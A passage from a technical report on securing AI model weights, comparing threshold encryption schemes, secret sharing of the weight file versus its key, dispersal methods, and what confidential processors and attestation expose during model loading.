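These are the same steps as in threshold ElGamal, except that the holders apply their shares to a hash they computed themselves. An attacker can't disguise an old request by multiplying its group element by another element, because they would have to find an input that hashes to the product.

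The scheme's security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption and on treating the hash as a random function, as it does for TDH2. A large quantum computer would break the scheme. The parties can create the exponent with the key generation protocols described earlier and refresh their shares without changing the function.

### How DiSE wraps a file key

A shared pseudorandom function is not yet an encryption scheme. Agrawal, Mohassel and colleagues (2018), in *DiSE*, built one that works with any such function and gave the first formal definitions of security for this kind of encryption. Applied to a 32-byte file key, it works like this:

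1. The machine that saves the model draws a 32-byte random number r. It computes a commitment, which is a hash of r and the file key together, and sends the commitment to the holders.
2. Each holder that accepts the request returns its part of the function's value at the commitment. The machine combines t parts into a value w.
3. The machine stretches w into 64 pseudorandom bytes and takes the exclusive-or of these with the file key and r. The wrapped key consists of the commitment and the 64 masked bytes.
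4. To unwrap the file key later, a machine sends the commitment to any t holders, obtains w again and removes the mask. It then recomputes the commitment from the file key and r, and rejects the result if the two commitments differ.

The commitment sent in step 1 makes w valid for only one file key, because the machine can't feasibly find a second file key that gives the same commitment. The machine therefore has to ask the holders again for each new file key. If it sent a random number instead, it could use the same w to wrap any number of other keys without another request.

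The commitment also hides the file key from the holders. HashiCorp's *Encrypting large artifacts and streaming workloads with Vault* describes a similar process where Vault receives only a wrapped file key, not the large file. But Vault unwraps the file key and sends it back, so the server has access to it. In DiSE, a group of fewer than t corrupt holders can't compute a file key even if they have the wrapped form.

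Each time the holders answer a request for a commitment, a corrupt requester learns a value w that opens one wrapped key. The requester can't use w to calculate the secret or open other wrapped keys, even with the help of t − 1 corrupt holders. The honest holders must still check who is asking and for what. They can't tell from a commitment which model it belongs to, so a developer could have them evaluate the function on the commitment together with a readable label. A request with the wrong label would then produce a useless value.

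DiSE could also encrypt the weights themselves with a single request, because a machine can stretch w to any length. But w would then act as the file key, so replacing the shared secret would mean re-encrypting terabytes. The machine would also have to process the whole file to compute the commitment before it could start encrypting. *DiAE* (Duc, Müller and Vizár, 2022) removes this delay with a different kind of commitment, so that a device with little memory can encrypt a message as it arrives. The delay makes no practical difference if DiSE encrypts only a 32-byte file key.

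### Wrong answers from holders

A false reply does more damage during wrapping than during unwrapping. Suppose holder 2 in the example returns 6 instead of 12 while a machine is wrapping a file key. The machine computes 18² × 6⁻¹ = 8 and masks the file key with bytes derived from 8. Honest holders will later produce 4, so the unwrapped file key will fail its check and the weights may be lost. If holder 2 lies only during unwrapping, the check also fails, but the machine can try again with other holders.

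*Trustless Distributed Symmetric-key Encryption* (Le Mouël, Godon and colleagues, 2024) defines a shared function as secure if its values at new inputs look random to an attacker who controls t − 1 holders. The function is strongly secure if that attacker also can't change a result without detection.

When the key is a shared exponent, holders can meet the stronger definition by attaching a proof to each reply, similar to the Chaum–Pedersen proofs for threshold ElGamal. The setup produces a Pedersen commitment to each holder's share, and the proof shows that the holder used the committed share. The requester can therefore discard a false reply and identify its sender.

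Replicated keys have no such proofs, but several holders can evaluate the function under the same key. *Robust distributed symmetric-key encryption* (Wang and Huson, 2020) addresses compromised servers that return wrong results. Comparing replies is a natural solution. In a 3-of-5 scheme, three holders have each key. If all five send a separate value for every key they have, any false value from two corrupt holders will conflict with at least one honest value. A majority vote can recover the correct value if one holder lies, but not always if two do. In a 3-of-7 scheme, it can do so even with two liars, because five holders have each key.

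Even without these measures, a machine can test a newly wrapped key by unwrapping it with other holders before deleting the unencrypted weights. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any two groups of three holders overlap, so the machine should try several groups.

Duc and colleagues found that DiSE's concrete versions and several follow-up schemes all failed to meet the stronger definition, and gave simple fixes that they proved secure. Agrawal, Dai and colleagues (2022) later found shortcomings in the original definitions too. A developer who wants to use DiSE should therefore start from a corrected version, not the 2018 paper.

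Le Mouël and colleagues included these fixes in a version that also replaces DiSE's trusted dealer with distributed key generation. Every holder must be online during setup, and the protocol stops if someone misbehaves, though it may not identify who did. They accepted stopping because an excluded party would have no assurance that the shared secret was random. Their Python prototype took moderately longer to set up than DiSE, but encryption and decryption took the same time.

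### Speed and later versions

Agrawal and colleagues reported that their fastest version, which uses only symmetric cryptography, reached up to a million encryptions or decryptions per second, or a delay of less than a millisecond with up to 18 parties. These best cases came from different configurations.

Detecting false replies takes far more computation. In the version with proofs, the requester performs 18 group exponentiations for each message in a 3-of-5 scheme, and each holder performs four. According to Dey and colleagues, this version handles at most a few hundred operations per second, even on a local network. They consider this too slow for payment companies, which may have to encrypt tens of thousands of records per second. But a company that loads its model 200 times a day needs only 200 unwrappings, which would take about a second in total.

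Later work mostly speeds up the encryption of many records. *Amortized Threshold Symmetric-key Encryption* (Christodorescu, Gaddam and colleagues, 2021) lets a trusted client encrypt a large group of messages with one request to the holders, but decryption still requires one request per message. Measured delay was up to 40 times lower and throughput up to 30 times higher in some settings. HiSE also reduces the number of requests needed for decryption by arranging the messages as the leaves of a binary tree, so that one request can decrypt a whole branch.

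This could protect the separate tensor keys in a CryptoTensors file without a master key. Suppose a model has 16 tensors and a machine needs numbers 3 to 14. These make up four complete branches: 3–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–14. The machine therefore sends four requests with HiSE and would send only one if it needed all 16 tensors. The scheme by Christodorescu and colleagues takes 12 requests for tensors 3 to 14. HiSE would suit a developer who spreads a model over several machines and wants each to receive only the keys for its own part.

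On one server, HiSE encrypted about 3,000 records per second and decrypted more than 6,000. It adds roughly 500 bytes to each record, or about 250 KB for a model with 500 tensors if each tensor is one record. The scheme relies on a new mathematical assumption, which Dey and colleagues justified only in an idealised model of the group.

One file key is simpler for a model that always loads as a whole. Dey and colleagues warn against protecting a large dataset with one long-term key, because an application that needs a single record would receive the key to the whole dataset. This risk matters little when the machine needs every tensor anyway, as long as each model has its own file key.

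Other successors deal with stronger attackers. *Adaptively secure Threshold Symmetric-key Encryption* (Mukherjee, 2020) covers attackers who choose which parties to compromise while the protocol is running. *EQuADiSE* (Sinha, Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) is meant to withstand quantum computers as well.

### Running AES on shares

DiSE produces its own kind of wrapped key, which existing equipment can't read. A developer who needs a standard AES ciphertext can have the holders run AES as a multiparty computation, a protocol in which several parties compute a result while their inputs stay in shares. The wrapping key never exists whole, and software elsewhere can handle the result like any other AES ciphertext.

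*MAESTRO* (Morita, Pohle and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast way to use a symmetric key while it stays in shares among three parties, one of which may be corrupt. The key is the exclusive-or of three random pieces. Party 1 has pieces 1 and 2, party 2 has pieces 2 and 3, and party 3 has pieces 3 and 1. Any two parties together have the whole key, so this is a 2-of-3 scheme.

Many steps of AES only rearrange bytes or combine them with exclusive-or, and each party can do these on its own shares without sending anything. The S-box is the difficult step because it replaces each byte with a value based on the byte's inverse in GF(2⁸), and finding that inverse requires multiplying shared values.

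To multiply a by b, the parties need all nine products of a piece of a and a piece of b. Party 1 computes a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ from the pieces it has, and the other two parties compute the remaining six products in the same way. Each party masks its sum with random numbers that cancel out when the three sums are added, then sends the result to a neighbour. The parties then have shares of the product in the same form as before.

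The inverse of a byte z is z²⁵⁴. Squaring is as easy as exclusive-or in this field, so the parties need only four real multiplications:

- z³ = z² × z
- z¹⁵ = (z³)⁴ × z³
- z¹⁴ = (z³)⁴ × z²
- z²⁵⁴ = (z¹⁵)¹⁶ × z¹⁴

The parties can do the middle two multiplications at the same time, so an S-box takes three rounds of messages. AES with a 128-bit key uses 160 S-boxes for each 16-byte block, in ten layers. Each party therefore sends 5,120 bits per block over 30 rounds.

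Morita and colleagues reduced the cost by splitting each byte into two 4-bit halves, for which multiplication is cheaper. They also tried looking up S-box values in tables that the parties prepare in advance:

| Method | Bits each party sends per block, including preparation | Rounds of messages, including preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, whole bytes | 5,120 | 30 |
| Half-bytes | 3,200 | 30 |
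| Half-bytes with a 16-entry table | 4,320 | 22 |
| Whole bytes with a 256-entry table | 6,080 | 12 |

These methods keep the key secret from one corrupt party, provided that party follows the protocol. To catch a party that sends false values, the others can check all the multiplications together at the end. This adds almost no communication but a lot of computation. In the tests with this check, a false value had at most about a one in 137 billion chance of going undetected.

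NIST's threshold call has attracted only three entries for symmetric encryption. MiniMPC covers AES, hash functions and message authentication codes. The Symphony team's entry covers the same three with separate schemes, including Maestro for AES. Threshcon covers Ascon, a cipher that NIST standardised for small devices. NIST's list gives no running times for any of them. Maestro shares its name and some techniques with the protocol by Morita and colleagues, so their measurements are probably a fair guide to its performance.

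Ascon's structure suggests that it would need less communication than AES. Its only nonlinear operation is AND, with 320 ANDs in each round of the cipher, and the standard encryption mode uses eight rounds per 16-byte block. If each party sends one bit per AND, as in the simplest three-party protocols, each party sends 2,560 bits per block over eight rounds of communication, plus a fixed amount at the start and end of encryption. But Ascon's standard encryption mode has a 128-bit key, and RAND asks for 256-bit encryption from SL2 on.

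### Weights or only keys?

A terabyte contains 62.5 billion AES blocks. Morita and colleagues measured their half-byte method on three 16-core machines that processed many blocks in parallel. At the rates they reported, decrypting one terabyte would take:

| Network between the parties | Without checks for false values | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s, delay up to 1 ms | 24 hours (729,822 blocks per second) | 15 days (48,924) |
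| 1 Gbit/s, delay up to 1 ms | 4 days (179,369) | 38 days (18,829) |
| 50 Mbit/s, delay 100 ms | 62 days (11,590) | 119 days (6,073) |

The delays are for a round trip. The measurements are for 128-bit keys and leave out the initial key expansion, which matters little for a large file. A 256-bit key adds about 40 percent, because AES then has 14 layers instead of ten. Each party would also send at least 25 times as much data as the file contains. By comparison, an ordinary processor can decrypt a terabyte in minutes.

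Decrypting the weights while the key stays in shares would keep the file key off the machine running the model. An intruder there couldn't leak the 32-byte key to an accomplice who already has the encrypted file. But the machine would still receive the decrypted weights, so this advantage hardly justifies waiting a day or more for each load.

Wrapping a file key is far more practical, though running AES this way can still be slow over long distances. NIST's AES Key Wrap method uses AES 24 times in sequence to wrap a 32-byte file key. With a 256-bit wrapping key and the half-byte method, that takes about 1,000 rounds of messages. The rounds would take around half a second in total if each message took half a millisecond to arrive, and around 50 seconds if each took 50 milliseconds. With DiSE, the machine sends each holder only one request and gets one reply.

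| | DiSE with replicated keys | DiSE with a shared exponent | AES on shares (Morita and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of holders | A small group | Any practical number | Three, one of which may be corrupt |
| What a corrupt requester learns | One file key per accepted request | The same | Whatever output the holders release |
| Are wrong answers detected? | Only if holders repeat one another's work | Yes, with proofs that identify the liar | Yes, in the version with checks |
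| What must be hard | Breaking ordinary symmetric cryptography | Decisional Diffie–Hellman, with a hash that behaves randomly | Breaking ordinary symmetric cryptography |
| Can holders refresh shares without rewrapping? | No | Yes | Yes |

When the holders run AES on shares, they should check that a request contains a genuine wrapped key before they release any output. Otherwise, an attacker could choose the blocks they process. They can run this check on the shares too, which isn't possible with partial decryptions.

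For five holders who change rarely, DiSE with replicated keys seems the simplest choice that doesn't depend on discrete logarithms. A shared exponent is better if holders change often or the developer needs to identify a holder who lies. AES on shares makes sense mainly when other equipment requires a standard ciphertext. Mature software may be harder to find than a suitable design. Visa's reference code, *DiSE* (2020), comes with a warning that it is a proof of concept and not fit for production.

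## Should the weight file be shared, or only its key?

Shamir's scheme works on any string of bytes, so a developer can split a terabyte weight file in the same way as a 32-byte key. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how often somebody has to load the model.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, so the file is 1 TB, and the developer wants a 3-of-5 rule. There are three basic designs:

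- Split the file with Shamir's scheme and use no encryption.
- Encrypt the file and split only the key.
- Encrypt the file, spread the ciphertext over the holders in fragments, and split the key.

### Splitting the file itself

Each Shamir share is as long as the secret, so the five holders store 5 TB between them. In return, the weights themselves have perfect secrecy, which no later advance in codebreaking can undo.

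The dealer needs two random coefficients for each byte of the file, or 2 TB of random data. Shor, Yadgar and colleagues (2018), in *How to Best Share a Big Secret*, measured how fast a server could produce such data. A Linux generator that collects noise from the machine's surroundings reached 1.15 MB per second, so 2 TB would take 20 days. An Intel processor instruction based on thermal noise reached 55 MB per second, or about ten hours for 2 TB. Stretching a short seed with AES reached 3,380 MB per second, or about ten minutes, but then the secrecy depends on AES again.

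Shor and colleagues concluded that true randomness is too slow for real storage systems. That seems too strong for an archive that a developer writes only once, because a ten-hour wait is bearable. A stricter objection is that the Intel instruction passes its noise through a cryptographic function, so even its output may not be random enough for perfect secrecy.

Krawczyk pointed out in *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993) that encrypting the shares for delivery also makes their secrecy computational. To avoid this, the developer would have to carry the disks to the holders.

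### One ciphertext and a shared key

Encrypting the file and splitting only the key takes 1 TB of storage plus a few hundred bytes. If each tensor has its own key, as in the CryptoTensors format, the header grows by about 0.25 KB per tensor. Zhu and colleagues found that a tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds to load, of which decryption took 0.055 seconds and copying data in memory took most of the rest. At that decryption rate, 1 TB would take about three minutes to decrypt.

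One copy of the ciphertext is not enough, however, because a failed disk would destroy the weights even if all five key shares survived. The key survives the loss of any two shares, so the developer needs three copies of the ciphertext, or 3 TB in total, to match that.

Each copy of the encrypted weight file also gives a thief everything except the key. A thief who copies the file this year can decrypt it in five years by stealing three key shares, or by stealing the file key from a machine that loads the model. Refreshing the key shares doesn't help if the file key leaks, and re-encrypting the weights doesn't affect the stolen copy.

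By contrast, one or two stolen Shamir shares of the file reveal nothing, and no key could open them later. A thief with two shares can still recover the file by stealing a third, unless the holders refresh their shares first.

### Spreading a file without copying it

Information dispersal, which Michael Rabin proposed in 1989, protects a file against loss with much less storage than full copies. Krawczyk describes a version that uses polynomials. With a threshold of three, it works like this:

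1. The developer divides the data into groups of three numbers.
2. The three numbers in a group become the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most 2.
3. Holder i receives the polynomial's value at i as a fragment.
4. Any three holders can recover the polynomial and read off all three numbers.

If the file contains the numbers 17, 8 and 3, the polynomial is 17 + 8x + 3x², and its values at x = 1 to 5, modulo 31, are the five fragments 28, 14, 6, 4 and 8. The earlier Shamir example used the same values, but only the 17 was secret, and the 8 and 3 were random. Here all three numbers are data, so each holder stores one number for every three in the file.

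A machine can recover the data from the fragments 28, 14 and 6 by calculating the changes between them, which are −14 and −8. The second change is greater than the first by 6. This is twice the last coefficient, so that coefficient is 3. The first change equals the middle coefficient plus 3 × 3, so the middle coefficient is −23, or 8 modulo 31. Subtracting 8 and 3 from the first fragment leaves the data, 17.

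Dispersal alone doesn't hide the data, because it adds no randomness. A thief with fragments 1 and 2 who knows that the last number is 3 can calculate the other two. A thief could plausibly know some of a model's weights if the developer built it on a published model. In *AONT-RS*, a 2011 paper presenting a commercial storage system, Resch and Plank add that repetitions in the file create repetitions in the fragments. A new random matrix for each group would prevent this, but the matrices would take up more space than the data.

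Many storage systems use a variant in which the first three fragments are the file cut into thirds. This saves computation, but anyone who steals one of those fragments can read it immediately.

### Krawczyk's method

Krawczyk solved this problem by encrypting the file before dispersing it:

1. The dealer encrypts the file with a new random key.
2. The dealer disperses the ciphertext into five fragments.
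3. The dealer splits the key with Shamir's scheme.
4. Each holder receives one fragment and, over a private channel, one key share.

In the example, each holder stores 333 GB and a 32-byte key share, for a total of 1.67 TB. Krawczyk used the same numbers of holders to illustrate the saving, with 66 percent more storage than the original file, compared with 400 percent more for Shamir's scheme.

A thief with two holders' data has two fragments of the ciphertext and two key shares. The fragments contain no more information than the whole ciphertext, and the two shares contain no information about the key. So the thief is no better off than someone who has the whole ciphertext and no key. Krawczyk turned this into a proof. Suppose a program could tell from two holders' data which of two files the dealer had shared. Then anyone with only a ciphertext could break the cipher by splitting the ciphertext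 into fragments, making up two random key shares, and using the program to tell which file was encrypted.

The proof assumes that the key stays secret. If the key leaks from a loading machine, a thief with two fragments can decrypt up to two thirds of the weights.

### All-or-nothing transforms

An all-or-nothing transform closes this gap. It scrambles a file so that anyone with the complete result can reverse it, but someone missing even one block can't feasibly learn anything about the original. Rivest introduced the idea in *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform* in 1997 to make short keys harder to guess. To test one 40-bit key on an 8 MB message, an attacker would have to decrypt the whole message instead of one block, which is about a million times as much work.

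The transform uses no secret key, so it isn't encryption on its own. If a developer applies it to the weights, then encrypts and disperses the result, a thief needs both the key and three fragments. Rivest estimated that his version makes encryption and decryption take about three times as long.

AONT-RS, the system that Resch and Plank describe, uses the transform without any separate key. To store a file with a 3-of-5 rule, a machine:

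1. adds a known value, called a canary, to the end of the file and encrypts everything with a random key
2. hashes the ciphertext, takes the exclusive-or of the hash and the key, and appends the result
3. cuts this package into three slices and calculates two more with a Reed–Solomon code.

Anyone with three slices can rebuild the package, hash the ciphertext and extract the key. A thief with two slices can't calculate the hash, so they would have to break the cipher to read them. In *Revisiting and Extending the AONT-RS scheme*, Chen, Laing and Martin (2016) found two ways the system leaks information when the ciphertext is small, and showed how to prevent them. These leaks are unlikely to affect slices of 333 GB. *Enhanced Threshold Schemes and their Applications* (Laing, 2018) reports that a generalised version is more efficient than Krawczyk's method, but that its security proof needs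 stronger assumptions.

Resch and Plank describe how the Museum of Broadcast Communications used a 10-of-16 arrangement across eight sites in the United States to store 40 TB of historic television and radio in 64 TB of disk space.

If the model weights are shared without a separate key, the developer has no key to guard or lose, but any three storage sites can read the weights together. With a separate wrapping key, the developer can leave storage to cloud companies and give the key shares to other people, who can check every request and use threshold decryption.

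### What loading the model costs

| | Shamir shares of the file | One ciphertext, shared key | Krawczyk's method | AONT-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total storage | 5 TB | 1 TB, or 3 TB with two spare copies | 1.67 TB | 1.67 TB |
| What holders send for each load | 3 TB | A few hundred bytes | 1 TB | 1 TB |
| What a thief must take | Three shares, 3 TB in all | Any copy of the ciphertext, plus three key shares or the file key | Three fragments and three key shares | Three slices |
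| What two holders' data reveals if the cipher is broken | Nothing | Everything, if the thief also has a copy of the ciphertext | Up to about two thirds of the weights | Up to about two thirds of the weights |

The amount of data that holders send matters most for a model in daily use. Over a 10 Gbit/s connection, 1 TB takes at least 13 minutes and 3 TB at least 40. A company that loads its model 200 times a day and fetches 3 TB of Shamir shares each time would fetch 600 TB a day. If it shares only the key, it can keep a single ciphertext next to the machines that run the model and ask the holders only to unwrap the file key. A company that shares the file itself could rebuild it once and keep a local copy, but it would then have to encrypt that copy and protect another key.

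Computation is a smaller obstacle. On one processor core, Shor and colleagues decrypted data with AES-256 at 3,425 MB per second, or about five minutes for 1 TB. AONT-RS ran at about 650 MB per second, which would take 26 minutes for 1 TB, because hashing was slow. Newer processors have instructions that speed up hashing, so the gap is probably smaller now. When they added disks and a network, encryption outperformed secret sharing because it moved less data.

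AONT-RS is also awkward for loading one tensor at a time, since a machine needs the whole package to recover the key. The developer could avoid this by packaging each tensor separately.

### Corrupted and missing shares

A holder who lies about a Shamir share can do subtler damage to a file than to a key. Changing one byte of the share changes only the matching byte of the weights, so the model might still run normally. Error correction with all five shares can repair the damage, but the combiner has to read 5 TB.

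In AONT-RS, one wrong bit in the ciphertext changes the hash, which gives the wrong key and ruins the whole package. The canary reveals the damage but not which slice caused it. The machine can try other groups of three slices, but each attempt requires hashing up to 1 TB. Smaller packages reduce the amount of data one error can ruin and the amount of hashing per attempt.

With Krawczyk's method, the dealer can sign each fragment and key share, or the holders can keep hashes of one another's data. Bellare and Rogaway (2007), in *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals*, showed that the hashes can reveal the message if the cipher is a one-time pad, whose key anyone can calculate from a message and its ciphertext. In their example, a thief has the ciphertext and one share from a 2-of-3 scheme, and knows that the message is one of two candidates.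 For each candidate, the thief calculates the key, then the missing key share, and compares that share's hash with the stored one, which matches only for the true message. Ordinary ciphers don't let the thief calculate the key this way, and Bellare and Rogaway proved the method secure with them if the hash behaves like a random function.

Hashing Shamir shares of the file itself creates a similar risk. A thief with two shares can guess the contents of the file, calculate the third share and check its hash. Guessing 1 TB of weights all at once is hopeless, but a separate hash for every few bytes would let the thief guess the file piece by piece.

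Replacing a lost holder is easiest when the stored data is ciphertext. A new storage site can collect three of Krawczyk's fragments and rebuild the missing one without being able to read the weights, whereas three Shamir shares or AONT-RS slices would let it read everything. Refreshing Shamir shares of the file also requires another terabyte of data for each holder, compared with 32 bytes for a key share.

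### When the file is worth sharing

Splitting the whole file makes sense for an archive that nobody expects to load for years, especially if the sites that store it don't trust one another. Storing the extra 4 TB costs little compared with training the model. But perfect secrecy adds little protection if encrypted copies of the same weights remain on servers or in backups, since a thief can take one of those instead. Almost any model in use has such copies, so splitting its file makes little sense. Even for an archive, AES-256 may well stay secure for longer than the weights have commercial value.

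With more sites, perfect secrecy takes less storage. Shor and colleagues tested schemes that pack several bytes into one polynomial. One of them, secure RAID, decoded data at about 4,200 MB per second, faster than AES. With such a scheme, each of 12 sites could store 125 GB, for a total of 1.5 TB. The shares from any two sites would reveal nothing, and those from any ten could recover the file, but those from three to nine would reveal part of the information. Krawczyk objected to such schemes because it is easy to measure how much they leak, but not how useful the leak is to an attacker.

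For a large collection of old models, Krawczyk's method is a better compromise. A hundred files of 1 TB would take 167 TB, compared with 300 TB for three encrypted copies of each and 500 TB for Shamir shares. Each model would still need its own file key. The key shares can be kept separately from the fragments. For example, five storage companies could keep the ciphertext while five other people or organisations control the wrapping key.

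## What is exposed when the weights are unlocked?

A machine must decrypt the weights before it can run the model, however the developer stores the encrypted file. Anyone who can read that machine's memory may get the weights, and perhaps the file key or the wrapping key too. What they get depends on where the weights and each key exist whole while the model loads.

### One load in three designs

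Suppose a developer has ten models, each with its own file key, and one wrapping key protects all ten file keys. Five holders share the wrapping key under a 3-of-5 rule. A loading machine, which contains the accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) that run the model, has fetched the ciphertext of one model and needs its file key. A separate server acts as the combiner.

With plain Shamir sharing, three holders send their shares to the combiner. It reconstructs the wrapping key, unwraps the file key and passes the file key to the loading machine, which decrypts the weights and copies them to the accelerators.

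With threshold decryption, three holders apply their shares to the wrapped file key and send the combiner only partial decryptions. The combiner combines these to recover the file key and passes it on, and loading continues as before.

The developer can also use a loading machine with a confidential processor, which keeps its memory encrypted and signs a report of the software it has started. The holders check this report, then encrypt their partial decryptions so only that processor can read them. The combiner handles only encrypted values, and the file key first appears inside the processor.

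| | Shamir shares combined on a server | Threshold decryption | Threshold decryption for a confidential processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the wrapping key exists whole | Combiner | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Where the file key exists whole | Combiner and loading machine | Combiner and loading machine | Inside the confidential processor |
| Where the plain weights exist | Loading machine and accelerators | Loading machine and accelerators | Inside the confidential processor and accelerators |
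| What an intruder on the combiner can open | Every file under that wrapping key | The files whose keys the holders release during the intrusion | Nothing |

### An intruder on the combiner

Once the holders combine their Shamir shares, the threshold no longer protects the key from anyone who can read the combiner's memory. An intruder with access to that memory during a single load can copy the 32-byte wrapping key and unwrap the file keys of all ten models, plus those of any model the developer later protects with the same wrapping key. The holders won't notice, because the intruder never has to send them a request. An unsealed Vault server gives an intruder more time, since it keeps its keys in memory until somebody seals it.

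Refreshing the shares wouldn't change the stolen key, so the developer has to create a new wrapping key. The developer must also re-encrypt all ten models with new file keys, since the thief may have unwrapped the old ones.

With threshold decryption, an intruder on the combiner gets only the file keys that the holders release during the intrusion. If the holders unlock one of the developer's ten models, the other nine stay safe and the developer has one file to re-encrypt. This assumes the holders reject requests the intruder forges. Threshold decryption helps less if the developer loads all ten models every day, because the intruder could then collect every file key within a day. It mainly benefits archived and unreleased models, which nobody loads during the intrusion.

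If an intruder gets a model's file key, the threshold no longer protects that model, because the intruder needs only a copy of the ciphertext to decrypt the weights.

### Delivery under a transport key

The combiner doesn't have to see the file key. The loading machine can create a key pair, called a transport key, and send the public half with its request to the holders, who use it to encrypt their partial decryptions. With ElGamal, the combiner can still combine the encrypted values, because multiplying two ElGamal ciphertexts also multiplies the messages inside them.

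In the earlier threshold ElGamal example, the wrapped message was (16, 8), holders 1 and 2 computed the partial decryptions 13 and 3, and the mask was 18. Suppose the private half of the transport key is 3, so the public half is 2³ = 8. All the arithmetic is modulo 23:

1. Holder 1 draws the random number 9 and sends 2⁹ = 6 and 13 × 8⁹ = 2.
2. Holder 2 draws the random number 2 and sends 2² = 4 and 3 × 8² = 8.
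3. The combiner applies the Lagrange coefficients, 2 and −1, to both parts. It gets 6² × 4⁻¹ = 9 and 2² × 8⁻¹ = 12, and sends these to the loading machine.
4. The loading machine computes 9³ = 16 and divides 12 by 16, which gives the mask, 18. Dividing 8 by 18 then gives the message, 3.

The combiner never sees 13, 3 or 18, and would have to break ElGamal to find them.

But a dishonest combiner could replace the loading machine's public key with its own, so that the holders encrypt everything to the combiner. To prevent this, each holder must check that the key belongs to an approved machine, for example by verifying a signature. The holders' work is also harder to check, because the usual Chaum–Pedersen proof reveals the partial decryption. Either the holders must prove a statement about the encrypted values, or the loading machine must decrypt and check each reply itself.

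A loading machine that can reach every holder over an encrypted connection can do the combining itself and doesn't need a separate transport key. A transport key is useful when another server relays the messages.

### How vetKeys deliver a key

The Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, offers a service called vetKeys that works this way. Groups of servers, called subnets, run the platform's programs, which are called canisters. The servers (nodes) of one subnet hold shares of a master key that they created by distributed key generation. They don't unwrap stored keys, but derive each key from the master key and an input such as a document's name. Internet Computer's *How vetKeys work* describes five steps:

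1. The user creates a new transport key pair and sends the public half to a canister.
2. The canister checks whether this user may have the key. If so, it forwards the transport key and the input to the subnet, along with a "context" that separates keys made for different purposes.
3. From its master-key share, each node computes one piece of the derived key and encrypts that piece with the transport key. Once 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 nodes have sent theirs, any node can combine them into one encrypted key. Here f is the number of dishonest nodes that the subnet can tolerate.
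4. The canister passes the encrypted key to the user.
5. The user checks that the key matches the context and input, then decrypts it with the private half of the transport key.

A subnet of 13 nodes tolerates four faulty ones, so nine have to cooperate to produce a key. The same canister, context and input always give the same key, so nobody has to store it. According to Internet Computer's *VetKeys*, the service is live, and users discard their transport keys after each session.

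A developer could use a model's name and version as the input and the derived key as the file key. The machine loading the model would act as the user, and the file header wouldn't need a wrapped key. But a machine that has received the key can keep it, so the developer would have to choose a new input and re-encrypt the file to revoke that machine's access.

The nodes let the canister decide who gets a key. If the canister's access check is faulty, nine honest nodes will help derive a key for the wrong person. A dishonest programmer could also write a canister that requests the same key again under the programmer's own transport key. The user's check in step 5 wouldn't reveal this, because it shows only that the delivered key is correct.

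The platform also backs up each master key on at least one other subnet. This protects against losing the key, but gives an attacker a second group of nodes to corrupt.

### Combining inside protected hardware

A hardware security module can combine Shamir shares internally, so the wrapping key never reaches the host server. But the module can't decrypt and run a terabyte model, so it has to send the file key to the loading machine. Anyone who breaks into the module also gets the whole wrapping key.

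A confidential processor can both recover the file key and decrypt the weights. In one such system, described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), an Intel processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system doesn't have. Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protection to the GPUs and encrypts the links to and between them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks that put the speed penalty below 7 percent.

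Attestation lets the holders check such a machine from a distance before they help it:

1. A program in the protected memory creates a transport key pair.
2. The processor signs a report that contains a hash of the software it started and a hash of the transport key's public half.
3. Each holder checks the signature, compares the software hash with a list of approved programs, and confirms that the transport key matches.
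4. The holders encrypt their partial decryptions with that transport key.

A stolen password is then not enough to get a file key, because the request must also come from approved software on a genuine processor. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, notes that attestation shows which code the machine loaded but not whether that code is correct. A bug in an approved program could still leak the file key.

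Every software update changes the hash, so someone must add each new version to the approved list. If one administrator controls the list for all five holders, they could approve a program that exports file keys. It would be safer for each holder to keep a separate list and review each new program independently.

The holders could instead send their Shamir shares to the confidential processor, which would reconstruct the wrapping key. An attacker who then broke into the processor could open every file. With threshold decryption, the attacker would get only the file keys released to that processor, so threshold decryption is better even when the hardware seems trustworthy.

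### Physical attacks on confidential processors

Several teams showed in 2025 that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat this kind of protection. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), two of the attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, used a device placed between the memory modules and the machine. Both exploited a weakness in the processors' memory encryption, which always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address.

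In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) reported using equipment that cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work, to extract an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date. With that key they could sign false reports for software running without protection. They also presented an Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as their own.

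For weight keys, forged attestation reports are the most serious problem, because the attacker doesn't have to get near the developer's data centre. They can buy a genuine processor, extract its attestation key, and sign a false report that the processor is running the approved program. If the holders rely on attestation alone, they will all accept the report and encrypt their partial decryptions to the attacker. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because every honest holder would make the same mistake.

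The holders can reduce this risk by accepting only specific processors that they know are in guarded data centres. The attacker would then have to tamper with one of those machines where it is guarded, which is much harder. Some blockchain projects are introducing lists of accepted processors or checks on location, according to Chuang and colleagues.

Intel and AMD don't promise to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change Intel's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also says they are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigations.

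Guards and locks don't stop every attack on attestation, either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Attestation depends on such secrets, so the holders should still require a separate login and keep their own logs of every request.

### Plain weights in the accelerator

All three designs leave unencrypted weights in the accelerator, because ordinary inference (running the trained model) can't use encrypted ones. The loading machine can delete the file key within minutes, but the weights stay in the accelerator's memory for as long as the service runs.

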